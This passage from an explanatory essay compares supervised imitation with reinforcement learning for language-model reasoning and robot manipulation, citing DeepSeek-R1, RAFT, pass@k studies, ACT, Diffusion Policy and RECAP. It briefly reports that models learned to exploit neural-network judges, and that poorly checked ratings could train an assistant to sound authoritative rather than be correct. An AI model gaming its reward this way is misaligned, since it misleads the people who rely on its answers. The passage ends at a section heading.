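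A generation–verification gap helps only if the judge is right. Gudibande and colleagues left programming requests out of their human ratings because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, and the workers also missed factual errors in ordinary answers. A reward model trained on such ratings would teach an assistant to sound authoritative. InstructGPT, by contrast, seems to have learned from its raters to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told the raters to reward humility. For problems with checkable answers, a program can replace the rater and check the answer regardless of its tone.

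## Experiments with mathematics and code: written solutions against trial and error

Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, so they can train a model either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions or by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the model's own attempts.

### One training step on a mathematics problem

Suppose a problem asks how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The training data contain the answer, 24, but no working. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then does the following:

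1. The model writes a group of solutions, for example 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program reads the final answer of each solution and gives 1 point for 24 and 0 for anything else.
3. Each solution gets an advantage, A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes every token more likely in solutions with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. Limits on the size of the change keep the model close to its earlier versions.

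If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training without worked solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped SFT. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

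During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" suddenly became far more frequent during training.

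DeepSeek left out worked solutions because the people who write them often omit the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. The finished factorization has the same problem because it leaves out the failed divisions.

DeepSeek also built an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, and a more polished reasoning model, R1, from the same base model:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
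| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was clearly much better than V3 at mathematics and much worse as an assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. V3's training after the base model included both demonstrations and RL, so this comparison doesn't fully separate their effects.

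To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations, first fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The resulting model followed instructions 71.7% of the time, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%, but scored only 59.0% on the AIME. A round of RL raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and further rounds of SFT and RL produced the final model. R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it had not simply memorized old competition problems.

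R1-Zero still depended heavily on imitation. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training enabled the base model to write plausible solutions that RL could select from. At a starting accuracy of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts contains two or three right answers on average. DeepSeek also found many answers by OpenAI's models on the web pages it had collected, so the text wasn't all written by humans.

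### Copying a model that already reasons

DeepSeek also compared RL with distillation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. The company trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of RL and another with SFT on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1's help.

| Test | RL on the small model | Copying R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

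Copying did better on all three tests, and by a wide margin on the two harder ones. If a good teacher is available, a developer with a small model should probably train it to copy the teacher. But R1 had learned its reasoning partly through RL, so the result doesn't show that solutions written by people would have worked as well.

Two projects from early 2025 used far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. The fine-tuned model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and it reached 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues reached 57.1% on the same test with 817 examples.

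A thousand examples are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the original model must already have had most of the knowledge, as with LIMA's 30 conversations. The examples seem to have taught it to reason at length and check its work. But models trained with RL wrote most of these solutions, so the two projects don't show that ordinary human text is enough either.

Conventional worked solutions seem to help much less. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, such solutions raised average accuracy by only about two percentage points, though the model was much smaller than the one in *s1*.

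### Copying the model's own correct solutions

The model can also write its own demonstrations. The simplest method in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is RAFT. The model writes four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. The process then repeats with the improved model. An extended version, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the solutions and limits the size of each update.

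The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. PPO is an older RL algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ almost matched GRPO while learning only from correct solutions. It amounts to filtered cloning with new attempts in every round. Xiong and colleagues count it as RL because it learns from rewards on the model's own attempts, but its basic loss is the same one used to copy human demonstrations. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking the model's own solutions, and little from the choice of RL algorithm.

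Training on wrong solutions can even do harm. When every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 makes them all less likely without showing the model a correct one. GRPO ignores such problems because their advantages are zero, and Xiong and colleagues found that this accounts for most of its improvement over the plain method. But training only on correct solutions, as RAFT++ does, also has a drawback. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, then its solutions became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

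### Problems without a checkable answer

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof, which a program can't check by comparing one number with another. A written proof may still be available for the model to copy. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested whether RL can make better use of it. The model writes some reasoning, and its reward depends on how likely that reasoning makes the reference answer:

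reward = log π(reference answer | problem, reasoning)

The update has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely, and the other is ordinary SFT on the answer.

The logarithm matters for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole proof is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising the per-token probability to 81% makes the whole proof about twelve times as likely, but its probability is still almost zero, so a reward based on the probability itself hardly changes. The logarithm rises from about −44.6 to −42.1, which is a large enough change to train on.

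For problems with short, checkable answers, this reward worked at least as well as a pass-or-fail check. For proofs and other long answers, trial and error with this reward only matched SFT on the written answers without any reasoning. The models did this by writing almost no reasoning of their own, and forcing them to write more made their results worse. These models were small, so larger ones might find more useful reasoning. Developers can avoid the problem by having models write proofs in a formal language that a program can check, as with AlphaProof.

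DeepSeek faced a similar limit with tasks such as writing, for which it had no reliable reward. For these tasks, it used human-made examples and ran only a few hundred steps of RL.

### Does RL add ability or make it reliable?

If a model solves a problem after RL that it nearly always failed before, it may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could occasionally do already. Researchers try to separate these explanations with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

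pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 tries.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% with 100 attempts.

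Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several open models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but declined with 256.

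A lucky guess can produce the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model answered 25 problems correctly, but in less than 5% of its attempts. It had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model would have written the RL model's solutions. For two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions about the same probabilities as its own most likely solutions. They conclude that current RL methods make models more efficient at finding reasoning the base model can already produce, but don't add new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because DeepSeek-R1's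 solutions contained approaches that the base model lacked.

Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and all were far from making full use of the base model. Their accuracy with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts.

This evidence supports the view that these models got the ability from imitation, though some of the starting models are poor examples of copying people. For the strongest programming model in the study, RL began from a distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from another model's outputs. Even with a true base model, an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts has little practical value unless the user has a way to identify the right attempt. A developer can do this by running automatic tests, but someone asking a mathematics question usually doesn't know the answer in advance.

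### Getting more from a base model without RL

A majority vote over a model's answers needs no checker, but it may help very little. On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 attempts raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much better results from models without further training. They raise the probability of every complete solution to a power α and sample in proportion to the result. This differs from lowering the temperature, which changes the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose starting with algebra leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, while starting with a diagram leads to three solutions with 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the model starts with a diagram 69% of the time, because that start is more likely overall. If the probabilities of the complete solutions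 are squared instead (α = 2), the model starts with algebra 57% of the time.

A computer can't list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes part of a solution, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring versions to which the model assigns a higher probability, and the process repeats. The model gets no feedback on whether its answer is correct. With their settings, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one solution.

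| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | Phi-3.5-mini, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

On mathematics, the new sampling method gave the Qwen model 87% of the improvement that RL did, and lowering the temperature alone gave it two-thirds. The programming results are less informative because the RL versions had trained only on mathematics. RL barely improved Phi-3.5-mini even at mathematics and damaged its programming, so the large difference between the methods on programming for that model reflects a poor training run more than a general weakness of RL.

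The method also needs a model whose likely solutions tend to be correct. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on a large amount of mathematics, some of it machine-written, so its success doesn't show that human text alone would be enough.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes another alternative to RL. The researchers make 5,000 copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. They test the copies on sample problems, keep the best ones and take a majority vote of their answers. According to a follow-up study, *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), this can match standard methods such as GRPO without gradient updates. The study's explanation is that many models with parameters close to those of a well-trained model are better at particular tasks, so random search can find some of them.

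This method still needs a score to choose the copies, so it replaces RL's search but keeps the reward. Voting may also account for part of the improvement, and it requires running several models for every question. But if random changes this small can achieve what RL does, most of the necessary skill must already be in the model. The follow-up study also cites an experiment in which reward-based training needed to change 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than supervised training did.

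### Why the answer depends on the length of the task

In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. They ran RL for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. They report that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model could not, however many attempts it was given.

Byrnes doubts that they proved this. Their graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 97% chance of failing all of them. The starting model was also a small distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment tested what further RL adds to a model that had already copied an RL-trained teacher.

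But even if the original model could never have solved these problems in practice, RL might only have made familiar steps more reliable, as in the earlier example of a task with twenty steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 10% of the time, and RL raises this to 95%:

| Steps in the solution | One attempt before RL | At least one success in 1,000 attempts before RL | One attempt after RL |
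|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 36% |

RL improves each step equally in both problems, but it seems to make an existing ability reliable in the three-step problem and to create an ability from nothing in the 20-step problem. The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of problems. Byrnes wouldn't call the 20-step result a new solution path, because the original model could already take each step.

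As with the ten menus, the model would never earn a reward on the 20-step problem itself, so it would have to improve on shorter problems first. Training on easier problems before harder ones is called *curriculum learning*. At 10% per step, the model solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to start learning. If that raises its reliability to 50% per step, it can solve a five-step problem about 3% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) claims that this kind of training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, which researchers were still debating that year.

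### Do copied skills survive a change of rules?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) argues that demonstrations can also teach a model to solve familiar problems without teaching it the underlying method. One of the paper's tasks was a card game in which the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions gave the new values.

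With text descriptions of the cards, accuracy under the new rule was 11.5% before this training. RL raised it to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. A navigation task replaced directions such as "north" with ones such as "left". RL raised accuracy on it from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

The card results are poor for both methods, so the navigation task provides most of the evidence. Chu and colleagues also found that their model needed some SFT before RL would work, because otherwise it didn't follow the required format. So even in their experiments, RL still needed demonstrations.

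In a later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin and colleagues dispute the general conclusion and trace much of the failure to training instructions that never changed. If kings are worth 10 in every example, a model can predict the demonstrations perfectly without using the rule. When they varied the instructions, SFT handled new rules much better, and adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder tasks. Wu and colleagues had also improved SFT's generalization by changing its loss. These results make Chu and colleagues' finding look more like a weakness of narrow demonstrations than a general limit of imitation. Still, a developer has to anticipate which features of the examples to vary.

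### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation works much like DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the human expert. The student writes a solution, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score for that token is log(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3.0. Training makes such tokens less likely.

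In an October 2025 article on the method, Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, cites results by the developers of the Qwen models. They began with a student of 8 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary distillation:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not given |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

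On-policy distillation did better with about a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those needed to train the teacher first. The teacher had learned its reasoning partly through RL, so distillation can transfer a skill between models with little compute but can't replace the process that first produced it.

### Frontier mathematics in 2026

By mid-2026, language models had gone beyond competition problems to produce new results that mathematicians were studying. One concerns the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Another concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial mapping has a polynomial inverse. The model's reasoning for the second result was apparently not public, so mathematicians were unsure how it had found the answer.

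Byrnes sees these results as consistent with most of the models' ability coming from imitation. A mathematician with the right background can follow such a proof fairly quickly, using concepts people had already developed. He contrasts this with Go, where self-play took three days to produce knowledge that surpassed what people had learned over centuries. One reader replied that human mathematicians also make discoveries by rearranging familiar ideas. We therefore can't tell from a proof's readability how much RL contributed to finding it, since RL may have taught the model which familiar idea to try next.

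No published ablation seems to separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining in the 2026 frontier models. An ablation removes one part of the training and measures what changes. Here, researchers would give the base model and the finished model the same problems and the same number of attempts. Outside researchers generally can't run this test because the leading companies keep their base models private.

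DeepSeek's results for R1-Zero from 2025 come closest, because they compare the same base model before and after RL.

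## Robots and vehicles in real use

Developers of manipulation robots, which handle objects with arms and grippers, still rely mainly on recordings of people doing the task, because learning by trial and error takes too long on a physical robot. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during its training. A robot arm that spent 200 seconds on each attempt at a task would need about 34 years to make that many attempts, even with no time spent resetting the scene between them.

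Rewards are another obstacle to reinforcement learning. The rules of Go determine who has won, but someone has to look at a folded shirt to decide whether the fold is good enough. Showing the robot what to do is often much easier than defining a reward.

### How operators record demonstrations

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALOHA, a system for recording human demonstrations. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy the movements. The system records images from four webcams and the positions of the arms' joints 50 times per second. It costs less than $20,000.

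The recorded action is the position of the leader arms, because the followers' position leaves out how hard the operator is pushing. If a follower presses against a lid, the lid holds it back while the leader keeps moving, and the gap between the two arms determines the force.

In one task, the robot had to open a small plastic condiment cup by tipping it over, nudging it into the other gripper, lifting it and prying off the lid. To plan this in advance, a programmer would need an accurate model of how the plastic bends and where it touches the grippers. Zhao and colleagues argue that having the robot learn to react to what the cameras show is much simpler.

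Collecting demonstrations by operating a robot remotely, or *teleoperation*, still takes a lot of time. Xiaomi collected 338 hours of demonstrations for taking apart Lego models and 400 hours for folding towels, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026).

### Action chunking and accumulating errors

The follower arms are accurate to within 5 to 8 millimeters, but an error of a few millimeters can make the robot miss the cup. The robot is then in a situation that the demonstrations may not include.

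The two usual remedies had drawbacks here. An expert could correct the policy's mistakes, as in DAgger, but Zhao and colleagues note that this takes time and feels unnatural with teleoperation equipment. Adding noise to the demonstrations, which works well in theory, could make such a delicate task fail.

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) predicts the next k target positions at once instead of only the next one. Fifty demonstrations in ten minutes average 12 seconds, or 600 actions, each. If k is 50, the policy makes 12 predictions per attempt instead of 600, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors.

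Chunking also helps with operators' pauses, which confuse a policy without memory. A chunk that covers the whole pause includes the movement that follows it. ACT can therefore handle pauses without using earlier observations. Those observations could lead the policy to copy its own last action, as in the brake light example.

The simplest version of chunking has a drawback. The robot ignores new images until it has finished a chunk, then may change direction abruptly. ACT can instead predict a new chunk at every step and average all its predictions for the current moment. The weight of each prediction is

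wᵢ = exp(−m × i)

where i is 0 for the oldest prediction and m controls how quickly the weights fall. With m = 0.1, the oldest of ten predictions has a weight of 1 and the newest about 0.41. The robot then responds to new images, but gradually. Since it makes a new prediction at every step, the reduction in the number of decisions is only approximate.

ACT learned from about ten minutes of demonstrations, with no reward and no practice by the robot, and succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on tasks such as opening a cup and inserting a battery. A small set of demonstrations can therefore be enough for a delicate task when the robot works under the conditions in which people demonstrated it.

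### Diffusion Policy and the choice between two good actions

Chunking doesn't solve the problem of demonstrators who do the same task in different ways. If people sometimes go around a T-shaped block on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages the two paths will hit the block. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still describes this averaging as a common cause of poor or unsafe behavior in robots trained by behavior cloning.

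Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, addressed it with a technique from image generation. Training works as follows:

1. Take a sequence of actions from a demonstration.
2. Add a random amount of noise to it.
3. Train a network to predict the noise from the noisy actions and the camera images.

To act, the policy starts with random numbers and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise until a usable sequence of actions remains. Different starting numbers can lead the policy to the left or right side of the block.

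The training loss is still a squared error, but it applies to the noise. When little noise remains, the partly cleaned actions already lean towards one side, so the network can complete that movement without having to give one answer that fits both sides.

The policy also has to stay with the side it picks, because if it picked again at every step, it could switch back and forth in front of the block. Diffusion Policy therefore predicts a sequence of actions, carries out part of it, and then plans again from new images. In the block-pushing test, it used both routes across attempts but stayed with one within each attempt. Two earlier methods favored one side, and another did not stick to either.

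Generating actions this way takes more computation than a single prediction. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only ten steps when the robot was running. Those ten steps took about 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

"Diffusion Policy: Visuomotor Policy Learning via Action Diffusion" reports an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks, some simulated and some on real robots. The policy improved on those methods because it could represent the demonstrations better. Like Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), it doesn't use rewards to decide which demonstrated way of doing a task is preferable.

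### From ten minutes to 100,000 hours

ACT needed few demonstrations because each policy learned a single task in a familiar setting. A household robot also has to deal with rooms and objects that were not in its demonstrations. To handle these, developers now usually use *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. To build one, they start with a model already trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations.

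For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers recorded people carrying handheld grippers with cameras, which is cheaper than having them control a robot. They collected more than 100,000 hours of movements in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. An existing AI model labeled the recordings in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short segment.

The handheld recordings taught the model how to move objects but not how to control a particular robot. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, with instructions like those a user would give. Both stages trained the model to reproduce recorded actions.

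The researchers measured the effect of more data using a subset of about 20,000 hours of handheld recordings. They tested the resulting models on storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. The second stage of training had included these tasks, but the test rooms and objects were new.

| Handheld recordings used | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
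| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The robot never completed the shoe task without handheld recordings to copy, but it succeeded 75% of the time with 20,000 hours of them. Doubling the model's size raised the average over all four tasks from 75% to 79%.

But the gains were shrinking. The last doubling of the data added six percentage points. If every further doubling added another six, reaching 95% would take about 200,000 hours of recordings. It could take more if the gains kept shrinking, or less if the robot data in the second stage also increased. The experiment doesn't show what happens between 20,000 and 100,000 hours.

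The fully trained model could also learn new tasks. With 36 hours of demonstrations for four tasks, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. There were ten attempts per task, so the models succeeded about 30 and 16 times out of 40, respectively.

Success was much lower on some simulated tests. On RoboDojo, which includes precise movements and long tasks, the model succeeded 13.93% of the time, compared with 8.80% for the next-best model. On another test, it completed 80.2% of simple kitchen tasks it had trained on but only 32.1% of unfamiliar combinations of steps. All these results come from Xiaomi's own researchers.

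### Doing the task and running unattended

A robot that succeeds 75% of the time has learned something useful, but its owner may still have to watch it. Physical Intelligence writes in *π\*0.6* (2025) that it is easy to get a robot trained to copy demonstrations to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

The difference grows when the robot repeats a task. Suppose its attempts are independent:

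| Success rate per attempt | Failures in 100 attempts, on average | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | about 1 in a million |
| 75% | 25 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 97% | 3 | 54% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 98% |

A 90% success rate may be enough for one job but not another, depending on what happens after a failure. A robot that takes too long to fold a shirt can put the shirt aside and start on the next one, but if a robot spills coffee into a machine, someone may have to clean up before it can continue.

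Speed also matters. A robot that always succeeds but takes ten minutes to fold a shirt may be less useful than one that sometimes fails but takes two minutes. Physical Intelligence measured speed and reliability together by counting successful attempts per hour, which it calls *throughput*.

### RECAP, step by step

Physical Intelligence tried to make its robots faster and more reliable with RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method improves a model that has already learned from people.

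They pretrained the model with a form of offline RL on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tuned it by ordinary imitation on demonstrations of each target task, which produced a policy good enough to start practicing.

RECAP then repeats the following steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator may take over to correct mistakes.
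2. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. This is the *value function*. It gives very low values to situations that tend to end in failure.
3. The change in this estimate determines whether an action was better or worse than expected. This is its estimated advantage.
4. The researchers label actions "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and retrain the policy on all the data, with these labels as part of its input.
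5. In use, the robot always gets the positive label, so it imitates the better actions.

The reward is −1 for each step before the end, 0 for a successful ending and a large negative number for a failure. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs another 300 steps to make a coffee. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230. The advantage over this period is

−50 − 230 − (−300) = +20

The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 320, the advantage would be −70, because the robot would have used 50 steps and ended up further from finishing.

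A value estimate can reveal mistakes long before the attempt fails. For example, a robot may pick up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and struggle to insert it later. If the value estimate falls as soon as the robot picks up the holder, training can label that movement negative as well as the failed insertion.

The labels serve much the same purpose as the target score in return-conditioned cloning, but each covers a shorter period. A lucky event late in an attempt therefore has less influence on how the policy treats early actions. Luck within the period a label covers can still make a poor action look good.

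Operators' corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues admit this is a simplification, because even an expert may intervene too late or choose a poor correction. They found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes, but people are less able to improve details such as the robot's overall speed.

The policy still trains by predicting recorded actions, as in cloning, but it also receives labels, based on the reward, that mark which of those actions were good. This method needs a starting policy that already takes reasonable actions, because the robot explores mainly through small random variations in what it has learned.

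### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. For the T-shirts and shorts and for the boxes, the table shows the effect of successive rounds of practice. For the varied laundry and the espresso, it compares the final policy with one that had learned from demonstrations of the task but had not yet practiced it:

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice | Final success rate |
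|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput rose by about 50% over two rounds | Over 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved | Below the other tasks |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved | Over 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput fell in the first round, then roughly doubled in the second | About 90% for folding and for labeling |

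The cloned policy already succeeded almost as often as it could on T-shirts and shorts, so practice mainly made it faster. Imitation alone would have been enough for someone who didn't need the laundry done quickly. Practice mattered more for espresso and varied laundry, where the starting policy failed more often.

In each round of T-shirt folding, four robots made 300 attempts without corrections. Each round of the box task used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. In a separate test, the researchers laid a T-shirt in a position that often caused the starting policy to fold it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, each round would take at most about 33 hours of robot time, excluding resets.

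The company's own article makes a larger claim than the paper, stating that practice more than doubled both throughput and success rate for espresso. If the success rate more than doubled to reach 90%, it must have started below 45%. Failures would then have fallen from more than 55% of attempts to 10%, a drop of more than four-fifths. The paper reports that failures fell by about half. That lower figure is safer to use and is still a substantial improvement.

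Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are better evidence of practical use than short demonstrations, but they were selected examples, and running without interruption doesn't mean that every drink, fold or box was good.

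### How much of the gain came from RL?

Corrections are demonstrations too, so a better result doesn't necessarily mean that RL was needed. A 2026 version of *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues) added a test of a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections. On the T-shirts and shorts, this policy did worse than one that also learned from its own unassisted attempts.

This supports using the robot's experience, but it doesn't compare methods using equal amounts of human work. The researchers could have spent the time on more demonstrations instead of judging attempts and resetting the robot. The relative value of corrections and unassisted practice also varied between tasks.

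The choice of RL algorithm also mattered. The researchers trained policies on the same laundry data with two established methods. One was a version of PPO, the algorithm used earlier for mathematics, and the other gave more weight to actions with a high estimated advantage. Neither improved much on the starting policy, and robots trained with the second method worked slowly. A poor result from one RL method therefore doesn't mean that the robot's experience is useless.

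A chess model can outperform the weak players it copies when their mistakes differ, so Amin and colleagues' claim that an imitator can at best match its demonstrations is too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible for a robot's speed. All the operators work through equipment that slows them down, so choosing their most common movements won't remove the delay. RL's penalty for each step favors moving faster than the operators did.

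RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts, correct some mistakes and reset the task. The researchers also tested each policy in the setting where it had practiced, so the results show that practice can make a cloned robot more dependable there, but not that it will be equally dependable in a different kitchen or factory.

### Brittle policies and misleading successes

A change that a person would barely notice can disrupt a robot trained by behavior cloning. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action (VLA) models on simulated tabletop tasks, varying the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, instructions, sensor noise and the robot's starting position.

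Higham and colleagues chose models that usually coped well with altered conditions. Two of them, π0.5 and VLANeXt, had average success rates reported at about 86% and 84% under such conditions. The researchers left out several models whose performance had collapsed, because they wanted enough successful attempts to study.

Some of those successes were poor. In one example, the robot had to move a bowl onto a plate. After a change in camera angle, it dropped the bowl, picked it up again and completed the task. This counted as a success, although a real bowl might have broken.

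The researchers therefore measured the robot's speed, the length of its path, how abruptly it moved and how much it opened and closed its gripper. Some pairs of models had similar success rates under the same change but behaved very differently. The experiments were in simulation, so they don't measure breakages in a real kitchen, but they show that a success rate alone is a weak test of whether a robot is ready to work unattended.

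More varied demonstrations are one remedy, and training on failures is another. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) argue that policies trained only on successful demonstrations learn too little about recovering from errors. They collect failures from a trained model's attempts at tasks, then train one action generator to imitate successes and another to imitate failures.

When the robot acts, the second generator helps steer the first away from movements associated with failure. The effect is stronger or weaker depending on how much their predictions differ. Zheng and colleagues report higher success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Both generators learn by imitation, but someone or something still has to judge which attempts failed, and that judgment is a simple reward even if the method has no value function.

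### Driving: more examples or better practice?

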